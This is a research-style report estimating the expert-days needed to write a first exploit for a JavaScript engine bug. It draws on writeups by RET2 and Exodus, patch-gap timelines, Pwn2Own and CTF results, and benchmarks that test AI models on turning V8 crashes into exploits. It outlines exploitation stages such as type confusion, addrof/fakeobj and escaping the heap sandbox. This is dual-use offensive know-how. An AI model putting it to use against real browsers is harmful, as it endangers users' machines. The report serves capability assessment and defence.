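# How long experts need, and what it costs, to write the first exploit for a new JavaScript engine bug

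## What is a first exploit for a JavaScript engine bug, and why does its cost matter?

A JavaScript engine is the part of a web browser that runs the code in web pages. Chrome's engine is V8, Firefox's is SpiderMonkey and Safari's is JavaScriptCore. Almost any web page can contain code written by a stranger, so a bug in the engine can give that stranger a way into the visitor's computer. An exploit is a program that uses such a bug to do something its author wants, usually to run instructions of their choice. The first exploit for a bug is the first one that works, and its author had no earlier one to copy.

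Software does much of the searching for engine bugs. A fuzzer, a program that feeds an engine huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, can find a crash overnight. Turning that crash into an exploit has traditionally required a specialist, and there are few of them.

### How engines come to confuse types

A JavaScript variable can hold a number at one moment and text the next, so the meaning of `a + b` depends on what the variables hold when the line runs. Checking their types every time is slow. V8, SpiderMonkey and JavaScriptCore all avoid this in the same way, according to *SafeJIT* (2026), a paper on a formally verified engine. The engine first runs a function in an interpreter, which executes the code step by step and records the types of the values used in each operation. Once the function has run often enough, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into machine code that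 assumes later values will resemble earlier ones. If an addition has only ever used small integers, the compiler emits an integer addition preceded by a type check, called a guard. If a value of another type fails the check, the engine falls back to the interpreter.

Until 2021, V8 had an interpreter and one optimising compiler, according to *Maglev* (2023). It has since added compilers, including Maglev, which arrived with Chrome 117 and sits between a quicker, simpler compiler and a slower, more thorough one.

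Guards take time, so a compiler removes the ones that its analysis marks as redundant. When the analysis is wrong, the machine code handles a value as the wrong type, an error called type confusion. For example, it may read a plain number as the address of an object, or treat a small object as a larger one and access the memory next to it. MITRE's *Access of Resource Using Incompatible Type ('Type Confusion')* defines the term more generally, covering any program that sets up a resource as one type and later accesses it as an incompatible one. *SafeJIT* describes type confusion as the standard first step in JIT exploits.

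Incorrect type handling was also the most common root cause among the engine vulnerabilities in *When Flaws Cascade* (2026), at 31.54%. That category includes more than compiler mistakes. In a 2024 post on the engine's defences, V8's developers wrote that roughly half of the bugs found and exploited in V8 were in its compilers. The rest were in places such as the interpreter, the parser and the garbage collector, which frees unused memory.

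Most of these bugs are errors of logic. The compiler's own source code may handle memory correctly while the machine code it produces does not. In his keynote *The V8 Sandbox* (2026), Samuel Groß of Google explained that writing the engine in a memory-safe language would not make a JIT compiler safe, because the attacker supplies the program that it compiles, and a single faulty optimisation can make the output unsafe. This makes the bugs awkward for exploit writers, because the crash can occur far from the mistake that caused it.

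### What a crash is worth

Even finding a useful crash can take weeks. Google fuzzes V8 continuously, so most of the easily found bugs are gone. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) ran Fuzzilli, a leading fuzzer for JavaScript engines, on V8 for 72 hours and found no bugs. While preparing for a hacking contest, the security firm RET2 (2018) spent about two weeks fuzzing JavaScriptCore, improving the fuzzer and sorting through uninteresting crashes before it found a promising one.

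An input that triggers a bug shows that the bug is reachable, but not whether an attacker could do any harm with it, as *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out. Some crashes are the engine shutting itself down safely. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Wang, Schiller and colleagues gave AI models 898 tasks, each built from a real bug and an input that triggers it. On the V8 tasks, the models did worse with bugs found by Google's fuzzers than with bugs reported by people, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that fuzzer crashes are often shallow.

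A serious bug can also have mild symptoms. One ExploitGym task began with a five-line input that triggered an internal check in a debug build of V8, which developers use for testing. In the release build, the same input caused only an ordinary JavaScript error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still developed it into code execution, but could not do so after Wang and colleagues turned V8's standard defences back on. Many JIT bugs rarely cause a crash at all, because the compiler just emits wrong code, according to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), another test of AI models on V8 bugs.

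*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla generally does not build exploits to see whether an attacker could use a bug. Mozilla rates a bug by its symptoms, such as a memory error that a testing tool reports, and assumes that anything with those symptoms is exploitable with enough effort. This is sensible for Mozilla because it lowers the risk of dismissing a dangerous bug and leaves more time for finding and fixing others. But it means that a high rating is not evidence that anyone has written an exploit. Of the 271 bugs that Mozilla announced finding with an AI model for Firefox 150, 180 were rated "sec-high", which does not require an exploit.

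### The stages of the work

There are seven stages between the crash and a dependable exploit. Lee and Brumley grade AI models on 16 finer steps, in much the same order.

| Stage | What the author has at the end of it |
|---|---|
| 1. Triage | A judgement on whether the crash matters |
| 2. Root cause | An explanation of the engine's mistake and of what sets it off |
| 3. addrof and fakeobj | The ability to learn where an object lies in the engine's memory (addrof), and to make the engine treat chosen data as a real object (fakeobj) |
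| 4. Access inside the heap sandbox | The ability to read and change the memory that holds JavaScript objects |
| 5. Access outside the heap sandbox | The same ability over the rest of the engine's process |
| 6. Code execution | The ability to run instructions of the author's choice inside that process |
| 7. Reliability | An exploit that works nearly every time |

Stages 4 and 5 are separate because of the V8 heap sandbox, a defence that confines memory corruption to the region holding JavaScript objects. Without the sandbox, a corrupted object could point anywhere in the process. With it, objects hold only positions within the region or entry numbers in a protected table, so corrupting them does not by itself give access to memory outside the region. In the sandbox's readme, V8's developers assume that an attacker can already change any memory inside it, because typical V8 bugs allow this.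 They therefore expect an ordinary bug to lead to stage 4, and the sandbox is meant to prevent stage 5. They say an attacker needs a second vulnerability, in the sandbox itself, to get past it.

This makes the phrase "an exploit for this bug" ambiguous. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security company Calif, describes a 2026 attack on Chrome that needed three vulnerabilities to take over V8: one in the Maglev compiler for access inside the heap sandbox, another to escape the sandbox and run code, and a third to leak information the escape depended on. Someone who already knows a way out of the sandbox can spend all their time on the new bug, while someone who doesn't must also find one. Two authors can therefore report very different times for bugs of equal difficulty. The heap sandbox is V8's own defence, and a V8 build can leave it out, in which case stages 4 and 5 can merge.

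Reliability comes last in the table but can take a good share of the time. An attacker may get only one try at a target, which is why Cheng and colleagues regard stability as critical for exploits that people buy and sell. Calif's team had a working demonstration of its whole chain at the beginning of May 2026, then spent a couple more weeks, on and off, raising its reliability to nearly 100%. How much reliability is enough depends on who is judging the exploit. ExploitBench runs each submission three times with the memory arranged differently and credits only what works in all three runs, but it always uses the same build of V8. Lee and Brumley leave out the harder question of whether an exploit would work on a machine whose browser version its author does not know.

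### Where the clock starts and stops

The time to write a first exploit starts when an expert has a crashing input. It includes all triage and root-cause analysis, but excludes time spent looking for the bug, such as RET2's two weeks of fuzzing or any time spent reading source code. Finding bugs and exploiting them are different skills, and Epoch AI, a research group, warned in June 2026 against conflating the two when judging AI models.

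An exploit writer may have a head start on an n-day, a bug that already has a public fix, because the fix shows which lines of the engine were wrong and so much of stage 2 is already done. A zero-day, a bug the vendor does not yet know about, has no fix to learn from. Of the two AI tests, ExploitBench gives the model the fix and ExploitGym withholds it by default. The time an exploit takes with the fix is a poor guide to the time it takes without one, and vice versa.

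The time to write an exploit is measured to a named stage, because reaching addrof in a week is a different result from reaching code execution in a week. The usual endpoint is code execution inside the engine's process. Cheng and colleagues describe this as roughly equivalent, for the user, to losing control of one browser tab. The rest of the computer is still protected because browsers run each site's code in a restricted process. According to Groß's *Sandboxing V8*, a full attack on Chrome requires a V8 vulnerability, an escape from the V8 sandbox and an escape from Chrome's own sandbox.

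The first exploit does not include the sandbox escape, which needs its own bug, often in quite different software. RET2 escaped Safari's sandbox through a flaw in the macOS service that draws windows, and built a second fuzzer to find it. The first exploit also excludes payload work, which makes code execution useful on a real target, for example by evading security software or staying on the machine afterwards.

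Many attempts end without an exploit, because the person writing it runs out of time or interest. These attempts are called censored, and they give only a minimum for the time needed. If someone stops after ten days without success, the exploit would take them more than ten days or cannot be written at all.

This report measures effort in expert-days. One expert-day is eight hours of work by one person experienced in browser exploitation. The number of expert-days can differ greatly from the number of calendar days. For example, Calif finished its exploits for the V8 bugs within two weeks of finding them, with a team of three part-time members. If all three had worked full days for ten working days, the total would be 30 days of work. If each had worked two hours a day, it would be 7.5. Neither figure would reliably measure the expert-days needed for one exploit, because the researcher who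 found the bugs had almost no background in browser research, AI tools did a large share of the work, and the two weeks covered more than one bug.

### When a model fails

The time needed to write a first exploit has become a practical problem for assessors, the people and bodies that measure what AI models can do. An assessor can give a model a crash and ask for an exploit, and fuzzers produce many crashes that can be used for such tasks. A success is clear, but if the model fails on a bug that nobody has ever exploited, the score doesn't show whether the model is too weak or the task is impossible. A reference exploit, meaning a known working solution, would show that the task is possible. For a fresh crash, however, the reference exploit is itself the first exploit, so an expert has to spend days writing it unless there is a less laborious way to show that the task is solvable.

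Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures on their benchmark may come from bugs that no one can exploit, and that they do not have a known exploit for every task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model they tested, solved 38 of the 185 V8 tasks in two hours each with the standard defences off. No one knows how many of the other 147 a better model could have solved. Two weaker models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often stopped early after judging a bug unexploitable. Nobody can check that judgement unless another model or a person has solved the same task.

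In an earlier test, one model's low score had more to do with the model than with the tasks. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned bugs in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. On the same test, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. That figure counts successful attempts rather than distinct bugs, so it does not show how many of the bugs are exploitable.

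Developers now rely on results of this kind when they release models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox 147 test among its evidence on cyber capabilities. Impossible tasks in such a benchmark lower every model's score, and an assessor who does not know about them will underestimate how dangerous a model is.

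## How long do exploit authors say the work took?

Few exploit authors publish their hours, but two security companies did. RET2 Systems (2018) reported spending about 100 hours, or 12.5 expert-days, on its JavaScriptCore exploit, starting from a crash. Exodus Intelligence's *A Eulogy for Patch-Gapping Chrome* (2020) reports a V8 exploit that took about three days, starting from Google's fix. For other exploits, the best evidence is a pair of dates, such as when Google fixed a bug and when someone published an exploit for it. All of these authors worked before AI models could give much help.

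### RET2 and Safari, 2018

RET2 wrote its exploit for Pwn2Own, an annual contest where researchers demonstrate zero-day exploits against browsers and other widely used software. The team was experienced in exploitation but had almost no experience with Safari or macOS, and had to buy a MacBook for the project. Gaasedelen described the preparation in *The Layman's Guide to Zero-Day Engineering*, a 2018 talk given with a RET2 colleague. The team first read everything it could find on browser security, including work on other engines. It then narrowed its search from the 3 million lines of WebKit, Safari's browser engine, to about 70,000 lines within JavaScriptCore. The two weeks of fuzzing and triage came after this preparation.

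RET2 Systems' *Timeless Debugging of Complex Software* (2018) describes how the team traced a crash whose cause was hard to find because the bug appeared only on some runs. The test program filled an array with one kind of object, but objects of another kind sometimes turned up in it. The problem persisted with the JIT compiler switched off, which ruled out a large part of the engine. An ordinary debugger was little use because the next run might behave differently, so the team used rr, a Mozilla tool that records one run of a program and lets the user step through it backwards and forwards.

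They traced one of the stray objects back in time and found two parts of the engine working on the same array at once. The garbage collector was checking which of the array's contents were still in use while the main program reversed their order. The collector missed some objects and freed memory the array still used. Gaasedelen guessed that perhaps three people in the world could have spotted this by reading the source code.

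Once the team understood the bug, they immediately knew how to exploit it. RET2 Systems divides the exploit into six phases, leading from the bug through addrof and fakeobj to code execution. JavaScriptCore had nothing like the V8 heap sandbox, so the team didn't need another bug to reach code execution.

The bug the team used to escape Safari's sandbox looked much easier. A fuzzer found it in less than a day, and the mistake was a missing check for negative numbers. But the exploit for it was about 1,300 lines long. The team dropped its first approach, then planned to adapt another group's published method. That failed because one bit in a value was always set, for no reason they could discover. They thought of a way to clear the bit, then realised it would break the rest of the exploit. According to Gaasedelen, all of this happened within about an hour one night.

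RET2 nevertheless gives the same estimate, about 100 hours, for each exploit. The estimate starts when the bug is discovered and includes studying it, exploiting it and making the exploit stable, so the engine figure covers almost exactly the work of writing a first exploit. One person working full time would need about two and a half weeks.

The estimate is rough. Two such different jobs are unlikely to have taken the same time, and because both were given the same round number, probably nobody recorded the hours. Still, the engine exploit could have taken as long as the other one, despite its more obvious route, because the engine bug was so much harder to understand. RET2 notes that finding a root cause takes minutes for some bugs and several days for others.

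After 100 hours of work on each exploit, RET2's full attack on Safari was still unreliable. On the team's own MacBook, it worked in about 85% of more than 1,000 test runs, and most of the failures came from the sandbox escape. At the contest, it failed in all three permitted attempts and worked on a fourth, according to the organiser, Zero Day Initiative (2018). If each attempt had an independent 85% chance of success, three failures in a row would happen only about once in 300 tries, so the contest machine probably differed from the test machine in some way that mattered.

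Gaasedelen gave a much wider range for whole projects, from two days to six months. The two-day figure is for someone who "produced" a Chrome or V8 bug, which may mean only that they found the bug, not that they wrote an exploit. Other projects took two weeks, a month or three and a half months. These times include finding the bug and, for a new target, learning how the software works, and not all of them are for JavaScript engines. The range is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to turn a crash into an exploit. Gaasedelen also warned that there is no upper limit on how long such a project can take, because the target may not contain the bugs an attacker needs.

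### Exploits written before users have the fix

V8's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix as soon as Google's developers add it. Users receive the fix later, after it has been tested, and security researchers call this delay the patch gap. During the gap, an exploit for the fixed bug still works against users' browsers. Several researchers have written these "n-day" exploits to demonstrate this, and the dates put an upper limit on how long the work can have taken.

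On 3 April 2019, a researcher at Exodus published a V8 exploit in *A window of opportunity* that worked on the then-current version of Chrome. Google had fixed the bug on 18 March, according to cur.at's *Researcher publishes Google Chrome exploit*. The exploit therefore took at most 16 days, about 12 of them working days. It may have taken far fewer, because the researcher may not have noticed the fix right away.

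Exodus's three-day exploit came in February 2020. Google fixed the bug in V8's public source on 19 February. The patched Chrome came out on 24 February (Groß and Glazunov, 2020, *CVE-2020-6418*), and Exodus published its post the same day. The post advertises the company's subscription service for n-day bug analysis, so Exodus had a reason to make the work look quick. But it can't have exaggerated by much, since only five days passed between the fix and the post.

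Attackers were using this bug before Google knew about it, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes another Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild*, so Exodus was not the first to exploit it. But Exodus worked from the fix, not the attackers' code, so its three days are still a fair measure of how long it takes to write an exploit without another to copy.

Exodus called the post a eulogy because it thought exploits of this kind were finished. Google had begun releasing updates every week or two. An attacker who spent three days on the V8 bug would still have to obtain a sandbox escape and fit everything together before the exploit stopped working.

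SecurityWeek reported that Rajvardhan Agarwal, an 18-year-old researcher, published a V8 exploit in April 2021, a few days after that year's Pwn2Own. Two other researchers had disclosed the bug, and Agarwal worked out an exploit from Google's fix before the fix had reached ordinary users.

Vumetric's *Google fixes exploited Chrome zero-day dropped on Twitter last week* (2021) reproduces a timeline from Martinez, the researcher who found the bug. Martinez reported it to Google on 5 April and sent a working exploit on 12 April. Google fixed V8 that day and made public a test for the bug with the fix. By 14 April other people were sharing a second exploit. If they started from the fix, they needed at most two days, the shortest time in any of these accounts. The seven days between Martinez's report and exploit are harder to interpret, because work on the exploit may have begun before the report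 or stopped for days after it.

Google (2022) says that it cut the patch gap from 35 days in Chrome 76 to an average of 18 days in later versions. The Record's *Another Chrome and Edge exploit published online* gives the new figure as 15 days and credits the change to research published in 2019. Either gap still leaves enough time for someone who needs only a few days to write an exploit. Other products that include V8 can take even longer to get fixes. OtterSec's *Patch gap to mobile renderer RCE* describes an exploit for the outdated copy of V8 in the browser that Samsung installs on its Galaxy S25 phone.

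Outsiders get less information about Firefox bugs. Exodus observed in 2020 that Mozilla seemed to keep security fixes out of its public source code until release, and to leave out the tests that would show how to trigger the bugs.

Published patch-gap exploits make the work look faster than it is, because a researcher can demonstrate one only by finishing before the fix reaches users. Someone who started on a V8 bug in April 2021 and needed five weeks would have missed that deadline, and would probably not have published a patch-gap exploit.

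These researchers also choose their bugs, which an expert who has to exploit a particular crash cannot do. *A window of opportunity* starts from a change in V8's public history that was picked because it looked promising at first sight. The change concerned arrays and the optimising compiler, and hinted at a type confusion. In 2020 Exodus again looked for a bug with a simple test and an easily understood fix.

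### Comparing the accounts

An intern wrote one of the exploits in the table as training. STAR Labs' *Deconstructing and Exploiting CVE-2020-6418* (2022) describes how the intern put the bug from Exodus's 2020 post back into a newer version of V8 and exploited it there. The table has no column for full-time or part-time work because the authors' daily hours are unknown.

| Account | Engine and year | Kind of bug | Starting point | People | Time | Stage reached |
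|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RET2 Systems | JavaScriptCore, 2018 | Timing error in the garbage collector | Crash from own fuzzer | Team of three, one of whom wrote the engine exploit | About 100 hours of work | Code execution, plus work on reliability |
| *A window of opportunity* | V8, 2019 | Type confusion in the compiler | Fix and its test | One | At most 16 days | Code execution |
| Exodus Intelligence | V8, 2020 | Type confusion in the compiler | Fix and its test | Unknown | About 3 days | Code execution |
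| SecurityWeek, on Agarwal | V8, 2021 | Compiler error | Fix | One | A few days | Code execution |
| Vumetric, on Martinez | V8, 2021 | Type confusion | Own discovery | One | 7 days from bug report to exploit | Code execution |
| Vumetric, on the exploit in circulation | V8, 2021 | Same bug as Martinez's | Fix and its test | Unknown | At most 2 days | Code execution |
| STAR Labs | V8, 2022 | Same bug as Exodus's in 2020 | Fix, public test and published techniques | One intern | Not given | Code execution |

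Four of the seven rows are based on the exploit authors' own writeups. Two of those writeups state a working time, *A window of opportunity* gives only a date, and STAR Labs gives no time at all. None of the seven exploits is for SpiderMonkey, so the evidence on Firefox is indirect.

Exodus's three days could mean three expert-days of work if one person worked eight-hour days, or nine if two people worked twelve-hour days. RET2's 12.5 expert-days are about four times the first figure and about 1.4 times the second.

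Several differences probably made RET2's work take longer. Exodus had the fix and a short test program that triggered the bug, and it says such tests significantly shorten exploit development. RET2 had only an intermittent crash. Exodus had also exploited V8 bugs twice in the previous year, while RET2 was learning a new engine. RET2's 100 hours also include making the exploit stable enough for a contest, whereas Exodus mentions no reliability testing.

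RET2's figure is the better precedent for a crash that nobody has yet explained, but it comes from one bug, which the team had picked as the most interesting of its crashes. The work might have gone faster for someone more familiar with JavaScriptCore, and might well take longer against the defences in a current browser.

### How much of an exploit is new

The authors could work at these speeds partly because they did not write everything from scratch. Exodus says the hardest part of a JavaScript engine exploit is often the first memory corruption, and the rest is relatively easy to reuse. *A window of opportunity*, for example, explains how the new bug leads to control over some of the engine's memory, then refers readers to an earlier post for the remaining steps to code execution.

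RET2 had no exploit of its own to draw on, but it did something similar by taking one phase directly from an article in *Phrack*, a long-running hacker magazine. STAR Labs' intern based the final stage largely on another researcher's blog post.

Sometimes almost all of an exploit can be reused for another bug. Gaasedelen's colleague, who wrote RET2's engine exploit, described two Safari bugs that other contestants exploited several months apart in 2018. The bugs were so alike that nearly the same code worked for both, with a few changes to handle defences Apple had added in between. RET2's garbage collector bug was completely different, but it also led to addrof and fakeobj, and from there the exploit's author could follow known steps.

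So the time for a "first" exploit is often the time it takes to connect a new bug to an old exploit. Most of the new work is triage, root-cause analysis and getting the first useful memory corruption, and exploit authors would not normally count the time spent writing the old code.

Old exploit code stops working when the engine's defences change. Some changes matter little. In 2020 V8 had recently begun storing memory addresses in a shorter form, which added a step to Exodus's exploit but did not make it much harder. The V8 heap sandbox had a larger effect. In 2020 Exodus could use its bug to get from the corrupted array to the rest of the process's memory. When STAR Labs' intern exploited the same bug in a version with the heap sandbox, the usual way of reaching code execution no longer worked, so the intern found a different technique that somebody had already published.

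The V8 times from 2019 to 2021 do not include time spent escaping the heap sandbox. They are most relevant today to someone who only needs access inside the sandbox or is working on a build without it.

### What the accounts leave out

Most published accounts are about bugs that the researchers were able to use. *Apple Safari* (Plaskett, Beterke and Geshev, 2018) describes an exception, a JavaScriptCore bug that the team found by fuzzing for the same contest that RET2 entered. Apple fixed the bug while the team was writing the exploit, because a Google researcher had independently found and reported it. The team could no longer use it at the contest and moved on to another bug. Outsiders know about the first bug only because the team thought the technique was interesting enough to write up.

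Other dead ends are less well documented. RET2's fuzzer for the sandbox escape produced many crashes that the team never explored. At least three teams, including RET2, found the bug that RET2 used for the escape. Gaasedelen suspected that more people knew of it but that few had tried to exploit it, given how difficult it was. If any of them tried and gave up, no account records how many days they spent, and correcting for abandoned attempts would require those figures.

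The reported times also leave out years of preparation. Gaasedelen remarked that nobody writes a blog post about searching the web for eight hours before starting on Safari, although RET2 regarded that work as vital. Gaasedelen's colleague had studied the public browser exploits closely enough to recognise a pattern in a new bug. The colleague estimated that only a couple of full exploits appeared each year, so anyone who wanted more practice had to write exploits for old bugs listed in Chrome's release notes. A figure in expert-days covers only the work of someone who has already done this preparation, and excludes the cost of training a new expert.

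People who write exploits to use or sell them have little reason to publish how long the work took. Project Zero (2021), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, studied a set of Chrome exploits from a highly capable attacker, partly to learn how that attacker developed them. Outside researchers had independently found and reported three of the four bugs, and two of their reports included a full exploit for the part of Chrome that runs web pages. The team could analyze the attacker's code to see which techniques it used, but finished code doesn't show how many people worked on it or for how long.

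## What do hacking competitions show about speed?

How much a competition shows about speed depends on its format. Pwn2Own entrants write their exploits beforehand and have half an hour on stage to demonstrate them. The results list who succeeded and what they won, but not how long they prepared. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams usually see the challenges only once the contest is under way, and Gaasedelen says it usually lasts 36 to 48 hours. A team that exploits an engine bug during a CTF can't have worked on it for longer than that. Google's v8CTF has no such limit because, despite its name, it is a bounty programme.

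### Browser entries at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own's "renderer only" prize is the closest to a reward for a first exploit. Entrants win it by running code inside the renderer, the restricted process in which a browser handles a web page. For the May 2026 contest in Berlin, Zero Day Initiative offered $75,000 for this on Chrome, Edge or Safari and $50,000 on Firefox. An entrant who also escaped the sandbox of Chrome or Edge could win $175,000. The renderer contains more than the JavaScript engine, so these entries don't all involve engine bugs.

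Each entrant gets three ten-minute attempts. The bugs must be new to the vendor and the organiser. If an exploit works but relies on a bug they already knew about, the entry is a "collision" and the organiser may pay less.

In *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024*, Childs (2024), who posts each day's results for the organiser, reported three successful browser entries on the second day of the contest. One clearly attacked V8, because it included a new technique for defeating V8's hardening. Edouard Bochin and Tao Yan of Palo Alto Networks won $42,500 for it, and it worked on both Chrome and Edge, which share the engine. Seunghyun Lee won $85,000 for an exploit that also worked on both browsers. The organiser draws the order of entries at random and pays less in later rounds, so a prize is a poor guide to how hard an exploit was to write.

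In Berlin the next year, two groups exploited Firefox's content process, its equivalent of the renderer. Neither escaped the sandbox, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025).

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists six browser entries in a schedule of 49. The table shows their results alongside those of the earlier entries.

| Contest | Entrant | Target | Bugs | Result |
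|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver 2024, day two | Manfred Paul | Firefox, with sandbox escape | Out-of-bounds write and an exposed dangerous function | Won $100,000 |
| Vancouver 2024, day two | Bochin and Yan | Chrome and Edge, renderer only | Out-of-bounds read | Won $42,500 |
| Vancouver 2024, day two | Seunghyun Lee | Chrome and Edge, renderer only | Use of freed memory | Won $85,000 |
| Berlin 2025 | Two groups | Firefox | Not given | Both worked, without a sandbox escape |
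| Berlin 2026 | Orange Tsai | Edge, with sandbox escape | Four logic bugs | Won $175,000 |
| Berlin 2026 | Yan and Bochin | Safari, renderer only | Not given | Failed |
| Berlin 2026 | Kiyong Kwak and Song Nuri | Safari, renderer only | Not given | Withdrawn |
| Berlin 2026 | Nguyen Thanh Dat | Firefox, renderer only | Not given | Failed |
| Berlin 2026 | Ben Koo | Firefox, renderer only | Not given | Withdrawn |
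| Berlin 2026 | Yoseop Kim | Firefox, renderer only | Not given | Withdrawn |

None of these browser entries was a collision.

In 2026, only one of the six browser entries worked, compared with 35 of the other 43, counting collisions. Childs credits the successful entry, against Edge, to four logic bugs, so it probably involved none of the memory corruption that makes up most of the work of an engine exploit. Nobody entered an exploit for Chrome. In 2019, two entries beat Firefox on the same day, each using a JIT bug (Childs, 2019, *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2019*).

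The five unsuccessful entrants may still have had working exploits. For the two failures, Childs reports only that the contestants could not get their exploits working in the time allotted. Yan and Bochin had succeeded against V8 two years earlier, and RET2's Safari exploit failed on stage in 2018 after working in most of the team's own tests.

The organiser had turned away a researcher known as ggwhyp, who then reported the planned Firefox attack to Mozilla. Mozilla released a fix in the week of the contest. Childs told Security Point Break that the fix had stopped other Firefox entries from working, but did not say which (*Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own*, 2026). The fix may well explain the two withdrawals.

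### What changed in 2026

The organiser had no room for ggwhyp because it had received far more entries than it expected. Nearly 100 arrived in the last 72 hours of registration, according to Security Point Break, and for the first time in the contest's 19 years the organiser rejected people who had working exploits. Submissions to its bug-buying programme overall had risen 450% in a year. Childs blamed the surge in contest entries on AI tools, which researchers were using to find bugs and write their registration documents.

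The surge is weak evidence that engine exploits have become quicker to write, because Childs did not mention AI tools writing the exploits and few of the accepted entries were for browsers. It does show that a bug is now harder to keep until the contest, since more people are looking for the same bugs.

The organiser has since restricted entry. For the October 2026 contest in Ireland, it accepted at most 80 entries and required contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from its programmes, with up to ten places for newcomers (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). That contest had no browser category, although contestants could attack a phone through its default browser. If the organiser keeps these entry rules, future results will come from an even more select group.

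### From calendar time to expert-days

Contest dates put only loose limits on preparation time. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) listed the targets on 12 March, eight weeks before registration closed. Someone who started that day and worked full time would have had 40 expert-days. But browsers are a traditional target at Pwn2Own, so an entrant could have started a year earlier. An entrant could also have written the exploit in a weekend.

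*Competing in Pwn2Own ICS 2022 Miami*, by doar-e, gives enough detail for a better estimate. It describes one entrant preparing, alone and after work, for a contest on industrial control software. The entrant had about three months and expected to work an hour or two each workday and probably double that at weekends.

One to two hours on each of five workdays and two to four hours on each weekend day add up to 9 to 18 hours a week. Over three months, or about 13 weeks, that is 117 to 234 hours, or roughly 15 to 29 expert-days. Reading "three months" as full-time work would give 65 expert-days, about two to four times as many.

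These hours were planned, not a record of time worked. They also cover much more than writing an exploit. The author spent a week or two choosing a target and about a month studying the program without access to its source code, then built a fuzzer to find bugs. The program was not a JavaScript engine either, so the 15 to 29 days should not go into an estimate for one.

The conversion is more useful as a warning that the same calendar time can represent very different amounts of work. Gaasedelen said that developing a zero-day could take three and a half months, which would be 17 to 34 expert-days at doar-e's pace and about 76 at full time.

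### What teams manage in 48 hours

The best-documented CTF for browser engines was held alongside the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, at the end of 2018. The contest lasted 48 hours and 636 teams took part, according to CTFtime (2018), a site that ranks CTF teams. Only 272 of them scored more than one point.

The 48-hour 35C3 CTF had a challenge for each of the three main engines, according to the contest's own list. Three teams solved the V8 challenge, which its author described as hard, and three solved the one for Safari's engine. One team also combined its Safari engine exploit with a sandbox escape before the contest ended. Nobody solved the Firefox challenge. Any teams that tried it count as censored attempts, but the list doesn't show how many tried or for how long.

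A 48-hour limit allows one person working without sleep to put in six eight-hour expert-days, and three people to put in 18. Most solvers probably used much less, because they had other challenges to work on and needed sleep. ptr-yudai (2021), in *From JavaScript to Kernel*, describes solving six exploitation challenges during the qualifying round of Google's CTF. One of them required an exploit for a modified version of Chrome, a sandbox escape and a takeover of the operating system's kernel. If the round lasted 48 hours, the six challenges took at most eight hours each on average, although the Chrome challenge may well have taken longer than the rest.

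Amy Burnett, who wrote RET2's engine exploit, had a similar experience at Real World CTF in China in 2018. Burnett's team needed someone for a Safari challenge and woke Burnett in the middle of the night. The bug was in Safari's JIT compiler, which Burnett had never looked at. But Burnett had read all the public exploits from other Pwn2Own contestants, recognised the bug as similar to one of theirs, and knew how to exploit it. The team was the first to solve the challenge. In the talk with Gaasedelen, Burnett said that getting from the bug to code execution was quick, but didn't say how many hours it took.

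Not knowing a particular compiler therefore doesn't necessarily add weeks of work for an expert with that preparation. RET2's 100 hours that year also included time spent explaining an unfamiliar kind of bug and making the exploit stable.

Later contests produced similar numbers of solves, from a wide range of people. *Exploiting V8 at openECSC* (lyra.horse, 2024) was written by someone who had found seven vulnerabilities in Chrome but had never before taken a V8 memory bug to code execution. *ZeroDays CTF Finals 2026 Writeups* (tlsbollei, 2026) describes a V8 challenge at an on-site final in Dublin with more than 150 teams. *InCTFi21 DeadlyFastGraph* (bi0s, 2021) covers a challenge for Safari's compiler, and hxp set one for QV4, a lesser-known engine in the Qt software toolkit.

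| Contest | Engine | Solves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35C3 CTF, 2018 | V8 | 3 | 35C3 CTF |
| 35C3 CTF, 2018 | JavaScriptCore | 3 | 35C3 CTF |
| 35C3 CTF, 2018 | SpiderMonkey | 0 | 35C3 CTF |
| 36C3 CTF, 2019 | QV4 | 2 | hxp |
| InCTF, 2021 | JavaScriptCore | 4 | bi0s |
| openECSC, 2024 | V8 | 6 | lyra.horse |
| ZeroDays CTF finals, 2026 | V8 | 9 | tlsbollei |

The V8 counts rise over time, and by 2026 players may have had help from AI models. But the challenges were not equally hard. The organisers of the 2018 contest warned players about their challenge, while the 2024 challenge has "Baby" in its name, which suggests it was meant to be easier.

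Scoreboards can also record when each solve happened. The one that lyra.horse reproduces lists the first solve at 18:02:34 UTC on 15 May 2024. But this time marks only the end of the work, since a scoreboard cannot record when a player opened the challenge or how many teammates helped.

### Why a fresh crash takes longer

CTF organisers pick bugs they expect someone can exploit. They usually reuse an old public bug or plant a new one by editing the engine's source code. Yun and Xu, in *Real World CTF 2019 Safari*, explain that they planted a bug in JavaScriptCore for that year's final and based the challenge on two full Safari exploits they had already built. Unlike someone investigating a fresh crash, players can assume that a solution exists, so they can skip most of triage and have good reason to keep going when an approach fails.

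Organisers also tend to show players where the bug is. The bi0s challenge files included the exact compiler change the organisers had made, which removed a single safety check. In a 2018 Google CTF challenge, archived by CTFtime, players were asked to review a custom optimisation step in Chrome. For the V8 challenge at 35C3, the organisers linked to a public report that they described as a rough walkthrough of the exploit. This spares players much of the root-cause analysis, which was the hard part of RET2's engine exploit.

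Some challenges switch off defences, but not always ones that affect a first exploit. The challenge in *turbofan BCE exploit* ran Chrome without its process sandbox, which a first exploit doesn't have to escape. The V8 heap sandbox makes more difference, and it wasn't yet a serious obstacle at the time of the V8 challenges from 2018 and 2021. Where a defence was in place, players sometimes had a published way around it. In the 2019 final, one team got past a JavaScriptCore defence with a method from a recent conference talk.

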